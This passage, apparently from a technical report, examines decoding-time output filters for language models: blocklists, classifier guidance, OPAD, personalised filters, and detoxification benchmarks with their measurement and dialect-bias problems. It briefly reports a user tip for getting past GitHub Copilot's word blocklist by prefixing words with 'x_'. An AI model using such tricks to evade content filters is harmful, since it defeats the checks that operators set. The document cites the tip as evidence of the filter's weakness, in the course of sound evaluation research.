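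| The speaker and audience | Use graphic medical terms only with doctors | The same sentence suits one reader and upsets another |
| The facts | Do not promise a refund that nobody has issued | "Your refund is on its way" reads the same whether true or false |
| The finished text | Answer every question the customer asked | The reply may still get to the last question |

*Personalised Classifier-Guided Decoding* (Coroi, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, gives the example of a doctor who may be comfortable with explicit language that disturbs a patient with the same condition. A classifier trained only on the wording could not tell the two cases apart, because the wording is the same in both.

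To enforce norms about the audience or the facts, the shop needs information from outside the text. It could check the payment record before each reply and, if it finds no refund, ban "your refund is on its way" in that reply only. This turns a norm about facts into a norm about words, but it has the weaknesses of word lists, because the model can still write "the money should reach you by Friday".

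### Duties to say something

Suppose the shop also wants every reply about a card to warn the customer never to share the security code. A list of forbidden expressions cannot enforce this. If a reply ending with the warning contains no forbidden expressions, the same reply without the warning contains none either.

A decoder can enforce a duty by controlling when the text may end. Models end a text with a special token, and an automaton can mask that token until the required warning has appeared. But the model may give the warning a low probability and keep generating other text until it reaches its length limit. The filter could instead raise the probability of continuations that lead to the warning, as FUDGE does for other attributes. If the warning is a fixed sentence, the simplest option is for the shop's software to add it after the model has finished.

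None of this ensures that the reply warns anyone. "Ignore people who tell you never to share your security code" contains the required words but gives the opposite advice.

### Quoting a word and using it

Suppose a customer complains that a shop employee said "you were too stupid to read the form". The shop may want to reply, "We're sorry that our colleague called you stupid." A ban on the word "stupid" would block this apology, even though it mentions the insult without insulting anyone.

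Real blocklists often have this problem. *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021) collects news sentences that contain words from common blocklists. One reads, "He reportedly called her a 'terrorist' when they first met." Another describes an urge to stand up and shout a swear word after several weeks with the in-laws. A third wishes rape on criminals. A word list treats all three the same way, although only the last expresses a wish to see anyone harmed.

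Filters that use classifiers can have the same difficulty. Asked why the US politician Rashida Tlaib had been censured, an unfiltered model repeated a profane public remark word for word. With Coroi's filter, which penalises candidate tokens by their toxicity scores, the model wrote "mother" followed by a blank. This lowered the answer's profanity score from 0.564 to 0.016 without changing its facts. Whether this is an improvement depends on the reader, since a newspaper might print the blank but a historian would want the exact words.

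The shop could exempt anything inside quotation marks, since an automaton can track whether a quotation is open. The model could then write 'As they say, "only a fool skips the instructions."' The punctuation shows that the words are a quotation, but not whether they are quoted with approval. That may become clear only after the quotation closes, from an apology or a statement of agreement.

### Principle-guided decoding

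A model that can tell an apology from an insult might apply the norm better if the shop states it in ordinary language. The weakness of such instructions is that models follow them unreliably. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On-the-fly Preference Alignment via Principle-Guided Decoding*, a paper at the ICLR conference, strengthen an instruction during decoding. Their method, OPAD, runs the same model twice at each step, once with the principle in the prompt and once without it. Call the resulting probabilities p_c(x) and p(x). The reward for token x is

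r(x) = log(p_c(x)/p(x)) + the same log-ratio for the previous token,

and the filter uses

p′(x) ∝ p_c(x) × exp(r(x)/β).

As the formula is written, the previous token's term is the same for every candidate, so it cancels when the program rescales the probabilities. What remains is

p′(x) ∝ p_c(x) × (p_c(x)/p(x))^(1/β).

OPAD therefore starts from the model that has read the principle and pushes further in the direction the principle has already moved it. A smaller β pushes harder. Suppose the principle "Do not blame the customer" lowers the probability of "you" after "The payment failed because" from 0.70 to 0.50. With invented figures, OPAD then gives:

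| Next token | No principle | Principle in prompt | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| you | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| our | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| the | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.46 |

At β = 1, the weight of "you" is 0.50 × 0.50/0.70, or about 0.36. The weight of "our" is 0.45, and that of "the" is 0.40. Dividing each weight by their sum gives the probabilities in the table.

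Zhu and colleagues had a language model compare two sets of responses from the same model, one generated with OPAD and the other with just the principle in the prompt. Some comparisons were ties.

| Model | Principle | OPAD better | OPAD worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | Personal | 56.0% | 7.5% |
| Vicuna 13B | Personal | 46.5% | 15.3% |
| Vicuna 33B | Personal | 39.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Personal | 35.0% | 15.0% |
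| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Helpful and harmless | 19.5% | 16.5% |

The personal principles specified a particular manner, such as that of an experienced researcher. OPAD's advantage was smaller for the larger Vicuna models, which followed instructions better to begin with, and it almost disappeared for a general principle that Llama's training already covered. Current models should therefore gain less from OPAD than these did. For helpfulness and harmlessness, drawing 16 responses from Vicuna 7B and keeping the one a reward model scored highest beat OPAD, winning 36.3 percent of comparisons to OPAD's 25.3 percent.

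Applying the principles too strongly made the responses worse. In a test with personal principles, OPAD won 55.5 percent of comparisons and lost 7.3 percent at β = 2, but won only 39.0 percent and lost 48.8 percent at the stronger setting of β = 0.5. Zhu and colleagues also warn that the text can become formulaic or rigid. Each token takes about twice as long to generate because the model makes two predictions for it.

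OPAD amplifies the principle's effect on the model's probabilities, even when that effect is mistaken. If a principle against blame wrongly makes "Your card expired in March" less likely, OPAD lowers its probability further. If the principle doesn't change the probabilities, OPAD has no effect. Where a ban backfires, as some did in Rana's tests, OPAD would tend to strengthen the unwanted effect.

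### Word lists in public use

Companies and regulators have mostly relied on much cruder rules, and the best-known ones don't appear to work by masking tokens.

In February 2024, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards (TC260) published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003). It calls for a keyword library of at least 10,000 entries, updated at least once a week. Each of eight risks to "socialist core values", such as incitement to subvert state power, should have at least 200 keywords, and each of nine kinds of discrimination at least 100. These minimums add up to only 2,500, so the provider decides what most of the list covers.

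The 2024 document recommends the 10,000 keywords but does not require them, although people often describe them as a legal requirement. It uses "should" to mark a recommendation, and ignoring a recommendation does not affect the overall assessment. Its successor, the national standard *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), numbered GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025 and moves the keyword library's specifications to an appendix marked "for reference".

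Under the current standard, providers may use keywords to clean training data and to detect forbidden material in what users type. Models that run on a user's own device need keyword libraries or similar technology to review their output. Testers can also use keywords to check samples of a model's output. None of these uses changes which token the model generates next.

The standard also limits both missed refusals and unnecessary ones. A service has to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to elicit illegal content, and it has to answer all others. In the reference test, the model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and at most 5 percent of the questions it should answer. The second set has to include questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and religious or other beliefs, so a keyword filter that blocked every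 mention of these subjects would fail.

GitHub Copilot, an assistant for programmers, originally came with a list of 1,170 blocked words. According to NYU's *Banned*, the list applied to both what programmers wrote and what Copilot suggested. Besides offensive terms, it contained "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist". GitHub stored the words as hashes, codes computed from the words, so users could not simply read the list. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, the NYU computer scientist who found it, said some entries seemed intended more to avoid embarrassment than to protect users.

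Programmers noticed the list's effects without seeing the list itself. In the forum thread *Copilot stops working on gender related subjects*, users reported that Copilot stopped making suggestions in files that contained "gender" or "sex". One worked in the fashion industry, where gender is an ordinary database field. Another suggested putting "x_" in front of the word. If that works, the list misses words it is meant to block as easily as it blocks harmless ones. GitHub now describes a filter that scans prompts and responses for harmful, offensive or insecure content before the user sees the response.

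An early version of *AI Dungeon* filtered only its output. *How to Do Things with Deep Learning Code* (2023) describes a function that replaced any of 114 profane words with asterisks after GPT-2 had written them. The list did not include "goddamned". Because the function ran after generation, it could not steer the story away from the scene that led to the swearing. The paper also describes a program that invents words and their definitions, which screened for hate speech with a list of about 5.8 million words and phrases.

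In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped with an error when it was about to write certain people's full names, including "David Mayer". OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged that name by mistake. The company did not explain the mechanism, but the abrupt stop suggests a check on the output, since a mask would more likely have led the model to write another name or an odd spelling. Many people are called David Mayer, and a rule that matches only the name applies to all of them, so even a justified block on one would also have blocked answers about the others.

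### Who sets the norm and the threshold

Sometimes a norm ends up serving a purpose nobody chose it for. C4, a large collection of web pages for training language models, excludes every page that contains a word from a blocklist. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examines whether this removes text by and about minorities unusually often, and reports that the list was originally used to keep "bad" words out of a search engine's automatic suggestions. There is good reason not to suggest "sex", one of the listed words, to someone who has typed two letters, but that reason doesn't justify discarding a page of medical advice that contains the word.

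In China, the state sets the norm, although companies including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek helped draft the current standard. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that has translated both documents, thinks China's standards for generative AI reflect the leadership's concern about content the Communist Party finds objectionable. It also questions how closely companies will follow the standards while rushing to release new models.

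Whoever sets the norm also has to decide how much of each error to accept. Suppose a classifier gives a probability q that a reply blames the customer. Let C₁ be the cost of blocking an acceptable reply and C₂ the cost of sending a blaming one. Blocking has an expected cost of (1 − q)C₁ and sending has an expected cost of qC₂, so blocking is cheaper when

q > C₁/(C₁ + C₂).

If the shop considers a blaming reply nine times as bad as a needless block, it should block anything with a probability q above 0.1. If it considers them equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. A better classifier makes q more accurate but does not determine how bad each error is, and the people who decide that may not be the ones affected. A company that fears an embarrassing screenshot has reason to set a high C₂ (the penalty for letting a blaming reply through), while its users put up with most of the over-blocking.

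### Filters fitted to individual users

One response is to let the threshold vary from user to user. *AI Dungeon* did this in the simplest way, by letting players turn the profanity filter off. Coroi's more elaborate version estimates each user's sensitivity to six categories, including insults, threats and profanity. The estimates come from PRISM, a dataset in which more than 1,500 people in 75 countries rated AI responses from 0 to 100. A user's weight for category c is

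w(c) = Σ d × T(c) / Σ d, with d = 1 − rating/100,

where the sums run over the responses the user rated and T(c) is a response's toxicity score in that category. During generation, the filter multiplies each candidate's six scores by the user's weights, adds them up and lowers the candidate's log-probability in proportion.

With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, this brought the toxicity scores of responses 21 percent closer to those of responses the same users had accepted. The average gap started at only about 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the improvement was about 0.002. The filter did respond to individual weights, since the reductions had a median cosine similarity of 0.845 with the user's own weights, against 0.765 with those of a randomly chosen other user. Because the second figure is also high, most of the pattern was common to all users.

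The weights are a doubtful measure of sensitivity. A user who rated every response 50 would get weights equal to the average toxicity of the responses they saw. Coroi acknowledges that the average weight reflects exposure as much as sensitivity. One version of the method treats users with the highest averages as tolerant and leaves their responses unfiltered, although the method elsewhere uses the same weights to measure sensitivity. The version that filtered everyone's responses also made them less toxic for users who had accepted more toxic ones.

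A more cautious version intervenes only when a candidate's score exceeds the median for responses the user has accepted. It affected 13 percent of prompts and reduced the gap on those by 34 percent.

*STEER-Away* (Trache, 2026), another Delft thesis based on PRISM, adapts a contrasting pair to each user. The pair is one model given two written contexts, one describing a careful assistant and the other a hostile one, so it needs no training. The program picks the contexts to suit the category to which the user seems most sensitive, then applies the DExperts formula. At the strongest setting, the gap between the model's responses and those users had accepted fell by 12.7 percent, while accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell only from 70.6 to 70.2 percent. With only the hostile context, the gap fell by 9.6 percent and accuracy dropped to 68.5 percent. Trache attributes the difference to the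 careful context, which gives the model something to move toward. At the weakest setting, both versions widened the gap.

The measure can also favour evasive answers. When asked why fat people are so lazy, the unfiltered model replied that being fat has no direct correlation with laziness. The version with both contexts said it was not sure why people might have that perception. That reply's toxicity scores were 78 percent closer to the accepted answer's, although the unfiltered reply rejected the stereotype more clearly.

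Both theses rely on automatic scores, with no user ratings to show whether people preferred the filtered responses. Such ratings would measure only what users want to read, while many norms protect other people. A customer who doesn't mind blunt language could reasonably choose a looser filter for their own messages, but the shop's model still shouldn't insult the courier who lost their parcel.

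## What demonstrations measure and what their averages hide

Like the two Delft theses, most published demonstrations rely mainly on automatic scores. Researchers run a model with and without a filter on a large set of prompts, have a program score the outputs, and report averages. A filter can do well on these averages and still damage many individual replies, or most of the replies to one group of users.

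### RealToxicityPrompts

Much of the current practice goes back to *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), a toxicity test that took 100,000 sentences from English web pages and used the first half of each as a prompt. Five language models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt.

The toxicity scores came from Perspective API, a service run by Google's Jigsaw unit. Each score, between 0 and 1, estimates the probability that readers would find a text toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that it is likely to make people leave a discussion. A text counts as toxic at about 0.5 or above. Gehman and colleagues reported the same two measures as the SASA and TRACE results. Expected (or average) maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores for each prompt, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability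 is the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation.

They also tried several ways to make GPT-2 less toxic. One, a word filter, masked every entry on a public list of profanity and slurs. Another, vocabulary shifting, raised the logits of tokens associated with non-toxic text.

| GPT-2 with | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts |
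|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.51 | 48% | 88% |
| Word filter | 0.48 | 43% | 81% |
| Vocabulary shifting | 0.46 | 39% | 80% |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 0.37 | 23% | 59% |
| PPLM | 0.32 | 17% | 49% |

The word filter barely helped, presumably because a model can insult people without using any word on the list. The averages also hide 327 very difficult prompts, for which every model produced at least one continuation scoring 0.9 or more. Some of these prompts looked harmless but ended in an opening quotation mark or a phrase such as "full of".

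PPLM's lead is smaller than it looks. It needed 14 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.2 for plain GPT-2, so Gehman and colleagues drew only 10 continuations per prompt instead of 25, which gave PPLM fewer chances to produce a toxic one. If every prompt carried the same risk, a 17 percent chance of at least one toxic continuation in 10 draws would correspond to 37 percent in 25. Because the risk varies between prompts, the comparable figure is between 17 and 37 percent.

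### At least one in 25

If each text has a 2 percent chance of being toxic, the chance that none of 25 independent texts is toxic is 0.98²⁵, or about 0.60. The toxicity probability, which is the chance of at least one toxic text, is therefore about 40 percent. With a 1 percent rate, it is about 22 percent. At higher rates the measure changes little. Cutting the rate per text from 20 to 10 percent halves the expected number of toxic texts but lowers the toxicity probability only from 99.6 to 93 percent.

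This measure does not determine the rate per text. GPT-2's 48 percent could mean that every prompt has a 2.6 percent chance of a toxic continuation, or that 48 percent of prompts always lead to one and the rest never do. A shop that sends each customer a single reply would send about 26 toxic replies per thousand in the first case and 480 in the second.

Repeated sampling also magnifies the classifier's mistakes. If a classifier wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless texts, a model that never writes anything toxic will still have a toxicity probability of 22 percent.

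Expected maximum toxicity has a different weakness. It treats a prompt with one continuation scored 0.9 and 24 scored near zero the same as a prompt with 25 continuations scored 0.9. It also doesn't measure severity. As Welbl, Glaese and colleagues point out in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), a higher score means the classifier is more confident that the text is toxic, so a plain insult can score higher than a veiled threat.

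Compliance, the share of outputs without a violation, is easier to interpret but doesn't measure what the rule leaves out. An empty reply, for example, complies with every ban. If the same program filters and checks the text, compliance will be close to 100 percent even if the rule doesn't match the norm. Small samples can also miss violations. If a shop checks 300 replies and finds none that blame the customer, it can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the true rate is below about 1 percent. At 10,000 replies a day, almost 100 could still blame the customer.

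### Fluency, variety and similarity

The usual check on quality is the perplexity of the filtered text, which depends on the model that computes it. In *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) scored unfiltered text from several models. When a larger model from the same family scored each one's text, Llama 3.1 8B had a perplexity of 3.54 and Qwen3-4B had 4.28. When Qwen3-14B scored both, the order reversed, with 4.46 for Llama and 4.09 for Qwen. Saglam and Kalogerias prefer the same-family scores, because a model assigns lower perplexity to text from its own family. But those scores come from two different scoring models, so we can't use them to determine which model writes better. They are more useful for comparing one model with and without a filter.

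Low perplexity can also be a sign of dull text. In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested UNIDETOX, a method that lowered the perplexity of GPT2-XL's output from 17.5 to 11.3. Dist-2, a measure of variety, fell from 0.43 to 0.33 over the same texts, so the model had probably become more predictable by repeating itself.

Dist-2 is the number of distinct two-word sequences divided by the length of the text, and Dist-1 and Dist-3 do the same for single words and three-word sequences. "We are sorry we are late" has six words, four of them distinct, so its Dist-1 is 0.67. These measures detect repetition but not meaning. Random words score very high, and a model scores higher for alternating between "you forgot" and "you neglected to", even though both phrases blame the customer.

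Similarity to the unfiltered output is a more direct test of how much a filter changes. Einbinder and colleagues measured it as the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the two versions of a response. High similarity doesn't guarantee that the meaning is unchanged. "You are to blame for this" and "You are not to blame for this" share their subject and nearly all their words, so their embeddings may well be close. The average also hides how the changes are distributed. A mean of 0.9 could come from ten slightly reworded replies, or from nine unchanged replies and one about something else.

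A filter is also supposed to change bad responses, so Einbinder and colleagues report results for safe and unsafe outputs separately as well as together. The separate results show two things that the combined average does not. On safe outputs, the competing methods lost similarity and helpfulness while value-filtered decoding lost little, as its bound on unnecessary interventions would suggest. On unsafe outputs, the methods performed about equally well.

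Ratings by a language model or by people can cover qualities that no formula captures. Model judges are cheap to run, but their verdicts depend on how they are asked to judge. In tests by Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, a judge that saw one answer at a time missed most of the loss in quality that appeared in side-by-side comparisons. People are slower and often disagree. When Welbl and colleagues had at least three people rate each text for toxicity, the raters' agreement was 0.48 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

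### How researchers test detoxification in 2026

The 2020 format is still in use. Shao and colleagues drew 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt and reported the same two toxicity measures. They took their prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of openly and subtly hateful statements about social groups, and scored the continuations with Detoxify, an open-source classifier.

Shao and colleagues used token-level filtering to detoxify training data. One model rewrites hateful texts, and at each step a filter lowers the logits of tokens that a second model, trained on hate speech, favours. GPT2-XL then trains on the rewritten texts. This cut its toxicity probability from 54 to 18 percent. (The paper's abstract gives the starting figure as 42 percent, but in the results table that figure belongs to two rival methods.) Perplexity rose from 17.5 to 21.5, and Dist-2 fell from 0.43 to 0.22.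 Shao and colleagues acknowledge that their method can weaken sarcasm, emotional intensity and other features of tone, and that they lack a systematic human evaluation.

Saglam and Kalogerias (ICML 2026) tested their method, TIDE, with different sampling settings. TIDE adjusts the embeddings of the prompt and leaves decoding unchanged. It tries small random changes, estimates which direction makes the continuation less toxic, and moves the embeddings that way until the toxicity score is below 0.5. The main test used the 1,199 challenging prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, but with three continuations per prompt at a temperature of 0.1, and a further test used 25 continuations at a temperature of 1.0. The table gives the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation for GPT-2 Large.

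| Method | 3 continuations, temperature 0.1 | 25 continuations, temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 63.9% | 99.1% |
| SASA, β = 100 | 62.1% | 44.3% |
| RAD, β = 100 | 4.6% | 22.6% |
| TIDE | 0.3% | 0.0% |

SASA appears useless at a temperature of 0.1 but cuts the rate by more than half at the other temperature. At 0.1, the model nearly always picks its top token, and SASA's adjustments are usually too small to change which token that is. A filter's published result may therefore not hold for an operator who samples at a different temperature.

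A few researchers have moved away from continuations. In *CausalDetox*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) evaluate on pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences with the same meaning. People wrote three acceptable versions of each toxic sentence in one of their datasets, and a language model wrote the paraphrases in the others. A filter's output can be compared with the non-toxic sentence, although a language model's paraphrase may itself have lost part of the meaning.

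The models in these papers are small. Saglam and Kalogerias tested nothing larger than Llama 3.1 8B and chose models without safety training because those are more likely to write something toxic. This makes differences between methods easier to measure, but the results are weak evidence of how the methods would perform on a current assistant that rarely writes anything toxic.

Many papers also leave out the simplest alternative, which is to tell the model in writing what to avoid. Einbinder and colleagues compared four ways of using a safety score with an unfiltered model but did not test a written instruction, although two of their three models had been trained to follow instructions. When An and colleagues tested SWAI, an instruction alone prevented toxic text in every case that called for harmless text.

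Shao and colleagues compared prompting alone with prompting plus a token filter. With a rewriting model of three billion parameters, a prompt asking it to remove toxicity lowered GPT2-XL's toxicity probability from 54 to 48 percent. Adding the filter lowered it to 26 percent, so the filter accounted for most of the reduction. With a rewriting model of seven billion parameters, the filter had almost no effect on toxicity and slightly lowered text quality. A demonstration on small models can thus overstate how much a filter would add to a larger one.

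### When the same classifier guides and grades

TIDE keeps adjusting a prompt until Perspective's score falls below 0.5, and the evaluation then counts the texts with Perspective scores above 0.5. The rate is therefore near zero almost automatically, whatever a human reader would think of the texts.

To check for this, Saglam and Kalogerias also scored the same continuations with Detoxify. For GPT-2 Large, they compared TIDE with RAD at a setting where both had about the same perplexity. TIDE's average maximum toxicity was 25 percent lower than RAD's under Perspective (0.156 against 0.209), but only 6 percent lower under Detoxify (0.114 against 0.121). On Qwen3-4B, TIDE kept a large advantage under Detoxify, with 0.091 against 0.237. TIDE seems to reduce toxicity, but most of its lead over RAD on GPT-2 Large disappeared when Detoxify did the scoring.

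The problem arises because every classifier misses some violations, and a filter that relies on the classifier lets them through. In the earlier example, about 15 percent of the replies that passed the shop's classifier still blamed the customer. If the shop graded those replies with the same classifier, it would find no blame.

Saglam and Kalogerias justify the threshold of 0.5 by noting that classifications made with it match those of human raters 88 percent of the time. That number comes from Gehman and colleagues, who compared Perspective's scores with their own judgements of 100 web documents. For 100 texts written by GPT-2, agreement was only 80 percent. It may be lower still for texts that a program has adjusted until they pass.

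Other papers have milder forms of the same problem. Einbinder and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B both to label the responses that trained their probe and to judge the final results. They partly made up for this by also measuring quality with a separate reward model. Shao and colleagues used Detoxify both to choose among candidate rewrites and to grade the trained model. This overlap can't explain most of the improvement, since the version that reached 26 percent did not use Detoxify to choose.

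Welbl and colleagues graded their results with Perspective, which they had also used to remove toxic documents from training data. They avoided this overlap in their output filter by using a separate classifier, but that classifier was trained on Civil Comments, whose toxicity labels come from Jigsaw, which also runs Perspective. Because the two classifiers learned from similar labels, they are likely to share some mistakes.

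### Scores that change over time

Jigsaw could retrain Perspective without notice, so the same text could get different scores in 2020 and 2023. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect by rescoring old texts. The number of toxic prompts in RealToxicityPrompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676. Of the 25,000 sentences Gehman and colleagues had chosen with scores of 0.75 or more, only 5,228 still scored that high.

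The change affected some models and methods more than others. Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored texts from HELM, a Stanford University benchmark that was then about six months old and covered 37 language models. The share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, which led to 24 changes in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd on the same outputs. For UDDIA, a detoxification method published only months earlier, expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.332 to 0.236.

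That 29 percent drop would be a respectable result for a new filter. A researcher who scores a new method today and copies the baseline's number from an old paper could report a large improvement for a filter that does nothing. This may explain part of the gap between the toxicity rate that Weng and colleagues measured for unfiltered GPT-2 Large and the rate that Liu and colleagues measured.

Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the generated texts with the date they were scored, and rescore the texts of every method they compare. For benchmarks that keep adding models, they suggest keeping a fixed control set of texts and rescoring everything if the control set's scores change.

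According to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will remain active until December 31, 2026, and its operators will not offer direct help with moving to another tool. After the shutdown, researchers will be unable to reproduce the Perspective scores in older papers or compare new methods with them on equal terms. They can keep a fixed copy of an open classifier such as Detoxify, which prevents silent changes but does not correct the classifier's errors.

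### What human raters confirmed

Welbl and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison of automatic scores with human ratings. They reduced toxicity in a 1.4-billion-parameter model by removing toxic documents from its training data, applying PPLM, and filtering whole outputs. The output filter sampled up to four continuations and returned the first that its classifier rated as almost certainly harmless, or the best-rated of the four if none qualified. With all three methods combined, toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts fell from 44 percent to 1 percent.

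Human raters agreed that the texts had become less toxic on average, but after strong detoxification they judged most continuations with a Perspective toxicity score above 0.75 to be false alarms. In the model trained on the most heavily filtered data, 30.2 percent of the texts that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

It is therefore harder to improve an already low score by making the text less toxic. Once most of the remaining flagged texts are harmless, a filter can lower the score further by avoiding the words that trigger false alarms, which stops the model from talking about gay people. Welbl and colleagues consider it unclear whether lowering the score further would make the text less toxic to a human reader.

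The 20-token limit also causes errors. It can cut a word short so that the remaining letters spell an insult, and it may leave a reader too little context to judge the text. Raters and the classifier tended to agree more on longer texts.

### Dialect and identity

The false alarms follow a pattern. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested whether detoxification makes a model worse at handling African American English (AAE), a variety of English spoken mainly by Black Americans. They applied four methods to GPT-2 Medium: PPLM, GeDi, output filtering and further training on non-toxic text.

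In one test, Xu and colleagues used perplexity to measure how well the models predicted existing tweets, without having them write anything. One set paired tweets in AAE with tweets of roughly the same content in what the researchers call White-Aligned English. Another set consisted of 1,000 non-toxic tweets that mentioned a minority identity with words like "gay" or "Muslim".

Detoxification made all of these tweets harder to predict, some more than others. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on non-toxic tweets in White-Aligned English and by 4.3 on tweets with identity mentions. Without detoxification, perplexity was already about three times as high for AAE as for White-Aligned English. As Xu and colleagues increased GeDi's strength, that ratio rose to almost 400.

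The extreme figure comes from a strong setting, and strong filters greatly raise perplexity on existing text. If a mask gives one word in a tweet a probability of zero, the perplexity of the whole tweet is infinite. The second test is closer to what a user would notice. Crowdworkers read the first half of a tweet and two continuations, one from plain GPT-2 and one from a detoxified version, and chose the better one for toxicity, topic, fluency and style. The test used 50 prompts in each dialect, and three people judged each example.

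The detoxified models were less toxic, but their continuations were worse for AAE prompts on all three measures of quality. The largest difference was in staying on topic, where raters preferred GeDi's continuation only half as often after an AAE prompt as after one in White-Aligned English.

Xu and colleagues trace the damage to the labelled comments these methods learn from. Annotators who don't know AAE often mistake it for rudeness. Many toxic comments also attack minorities, so words for those groups appear disproportionately in texts labelled toxic. A classifier can then lower its error rate by treating the dialect or these words as signs of toxicity, and a filter that uses the classifier steers the language model away from both.

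Welbl and colleagues found similar effects in a different model. Removing toxic documents from the training data hurt its predictions more for text about women than for text about men, and more for African American English (AAE) than for White-Aligned English. With tweets as prompts, Perspective flagged at least one continuation as toxic for 72 percent of AAE tweets and 59 percent of White-Aligned English tweets. After detoxification, the figures were 22 and 14 percent. Human raters judged 11 percent of continuations toxic for AAE and 10 percent for White-Aligned English before detoxification, and 2 and 4 percent afterwards. The margins of error were too wide to distinguish the dialects in either case.

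A small rise in perplexity doesn't rule out this kind of harm. Welbl and colleagues prove that if an output filter has at least a probability ε of accepting any given text, the average loss per token, which is the logarithm of perplexity, rises by at most −ln(ε)/n for a text of n tokens. Suppose a filter discards 99 percent of texts about women and keeps everything else. Then ε is 0.01, so for a text of 100 tokens the loss rises by at most 4.6/100, or 0.046, and perplexity rises by less than 5 percent.

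The 2021 numbers describe GPT-2 Medium and a model with 1.4 billion parameters, both far behind current models. It is uncertain how much of the bias remains in current classifiers. The mechanism is still visible in at least one 2026 method, SWAI, whose list of the 50 most toxic tokens includes "black" and "woman". The filter by Shao and colleagues suppresses tokens favoured by a model trained on hate speech about gender, race, religion and sexual orientation, and such a model may well favour the names of the targeted groups. Neither Shao and colleagues nor Saglam and Kalogerias break down their main results by dialect, so their averages can't show whether the problem has gone away.

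### What a claim to preserve context has to report

Developers often say that a filter removes unwanted language while preserving context. Context here means what the reader needs from the text, including the facts, the answer to the question and who did what to whom. Toxicity scores don't measure any of this, and perplexity and similarity measure it poorly.

The basic evidence is paired outputs, in which the same model answers the same message with and without the filter, at the temperature that users will get. The report should separate out the messages where the unfiltered reply was already acceptable, because there the filter brings no benefit to offset any loss in quality. For the remaining messages, it should check whether the filtered reply still does its job. The Taboo experiment tested this directly by having people guess the word. A shop could test a reply about a failed payment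 by giving people only the filtered version and seeing whether they can fix the payment.

The test should include messages that call for suspicious words in the answer. For example, a customer may quote an employee's insult and expect an apology, or ask whether a product suits a Muslim household. If the test contains only requests for harmful or abusive text, a filter that avoids every sensitive subject will score very well.

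Results also have to be broken down by dialect and subject. Suppose the shop tests 900 messages in standard English and 100 in AAE, and the filter removes the crucial step from 2 percent of the replies to the standard English messages and 20 percent of the replies to the AAE messages. The overall loss is 3.8 percent, which looks tolerable. With only 100 AAE messages, the 20 percent figure has a margin of error of about plus or minus 8 percentage points, so the shop would need many more of them to tell whether a smaller gap is real.

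The comparison should include the same model given a written instruction instead of the filter, because a filter that preserves context no better than a sentence in the prompt may not be worth running. The person or program that grades the replies should have had no part in guiding the filter. The developers should also publish the texts, the version of any classifier, and the date of scoring. Readers can then look for problems that nobody thought to measure, such as a threat that remains after the filter has removed the swear words.

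## Why acceptable tone is not the same as ethical conduct

A filter can remove every rude word from a model's output and still leave lies, threats and unfair decisions in place. The argument for separating tone from ethics has four steps:

1. A tone constraint applies only to the wording of a text, so its verdict is the same whenever the words are the same.
2. Whether it is ethical to send those words also depends on whether they are true, what they lead to, why the system produced them and what else the system does.
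3. The same words can therefore be right to send in one case and wrong in another.
4. So a model can comply perfectly with a tone constraint, and it remains an open question whether it behaves ethically.

The shop's reply "Our bank's server was down" illustrates the third step. Its tone is equally good whether it is true or false. If the server was down, the reply is a helpful explanation. If the customer's card had expired instead, the reply is false, and the customer will probably try the same card again tomorrow.

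The first step holds only for rules strictly about tone. A rule that also checks the payment record covers more of the shop's conduct, but it is no longer just a rule about tone. The fourth step leaves open the possibility that polite models usually behave well, in which case tone would be useful evidence of conduct. Only experiments can show whether it is, and the results of several published ones are discouraging.

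### How a tone constraint can favour falsehoods

Suppose a customer has mistyped a card number and the shop's model has three possible replies. The shop applies an ideal filter, one that removes every reply that blames the customer and keeps the rest in proportion. With invented figures:

| Reply | True? | Blames the customer? | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You entered the wrong card number." | Yes | Yes | 0.70 | 0 |
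| "The card number doesn't match. Could you check it?" | Yes | No | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| "Our bank's server was down." | No | No | 0.15 | 0.50 |

Compliance is 100 percent, but the share of false replies has risen from 15 to 50 percent. By Bayes' rule,

P(false | no blame) = P(false) × P(no blame | false) / P(no blame),

which is 0.15 × 1 / 0.30 here. The share of false replies rises whenever false replies satisfy the constraint more often than replies in general do. That is likely when the truth is unwelcome.

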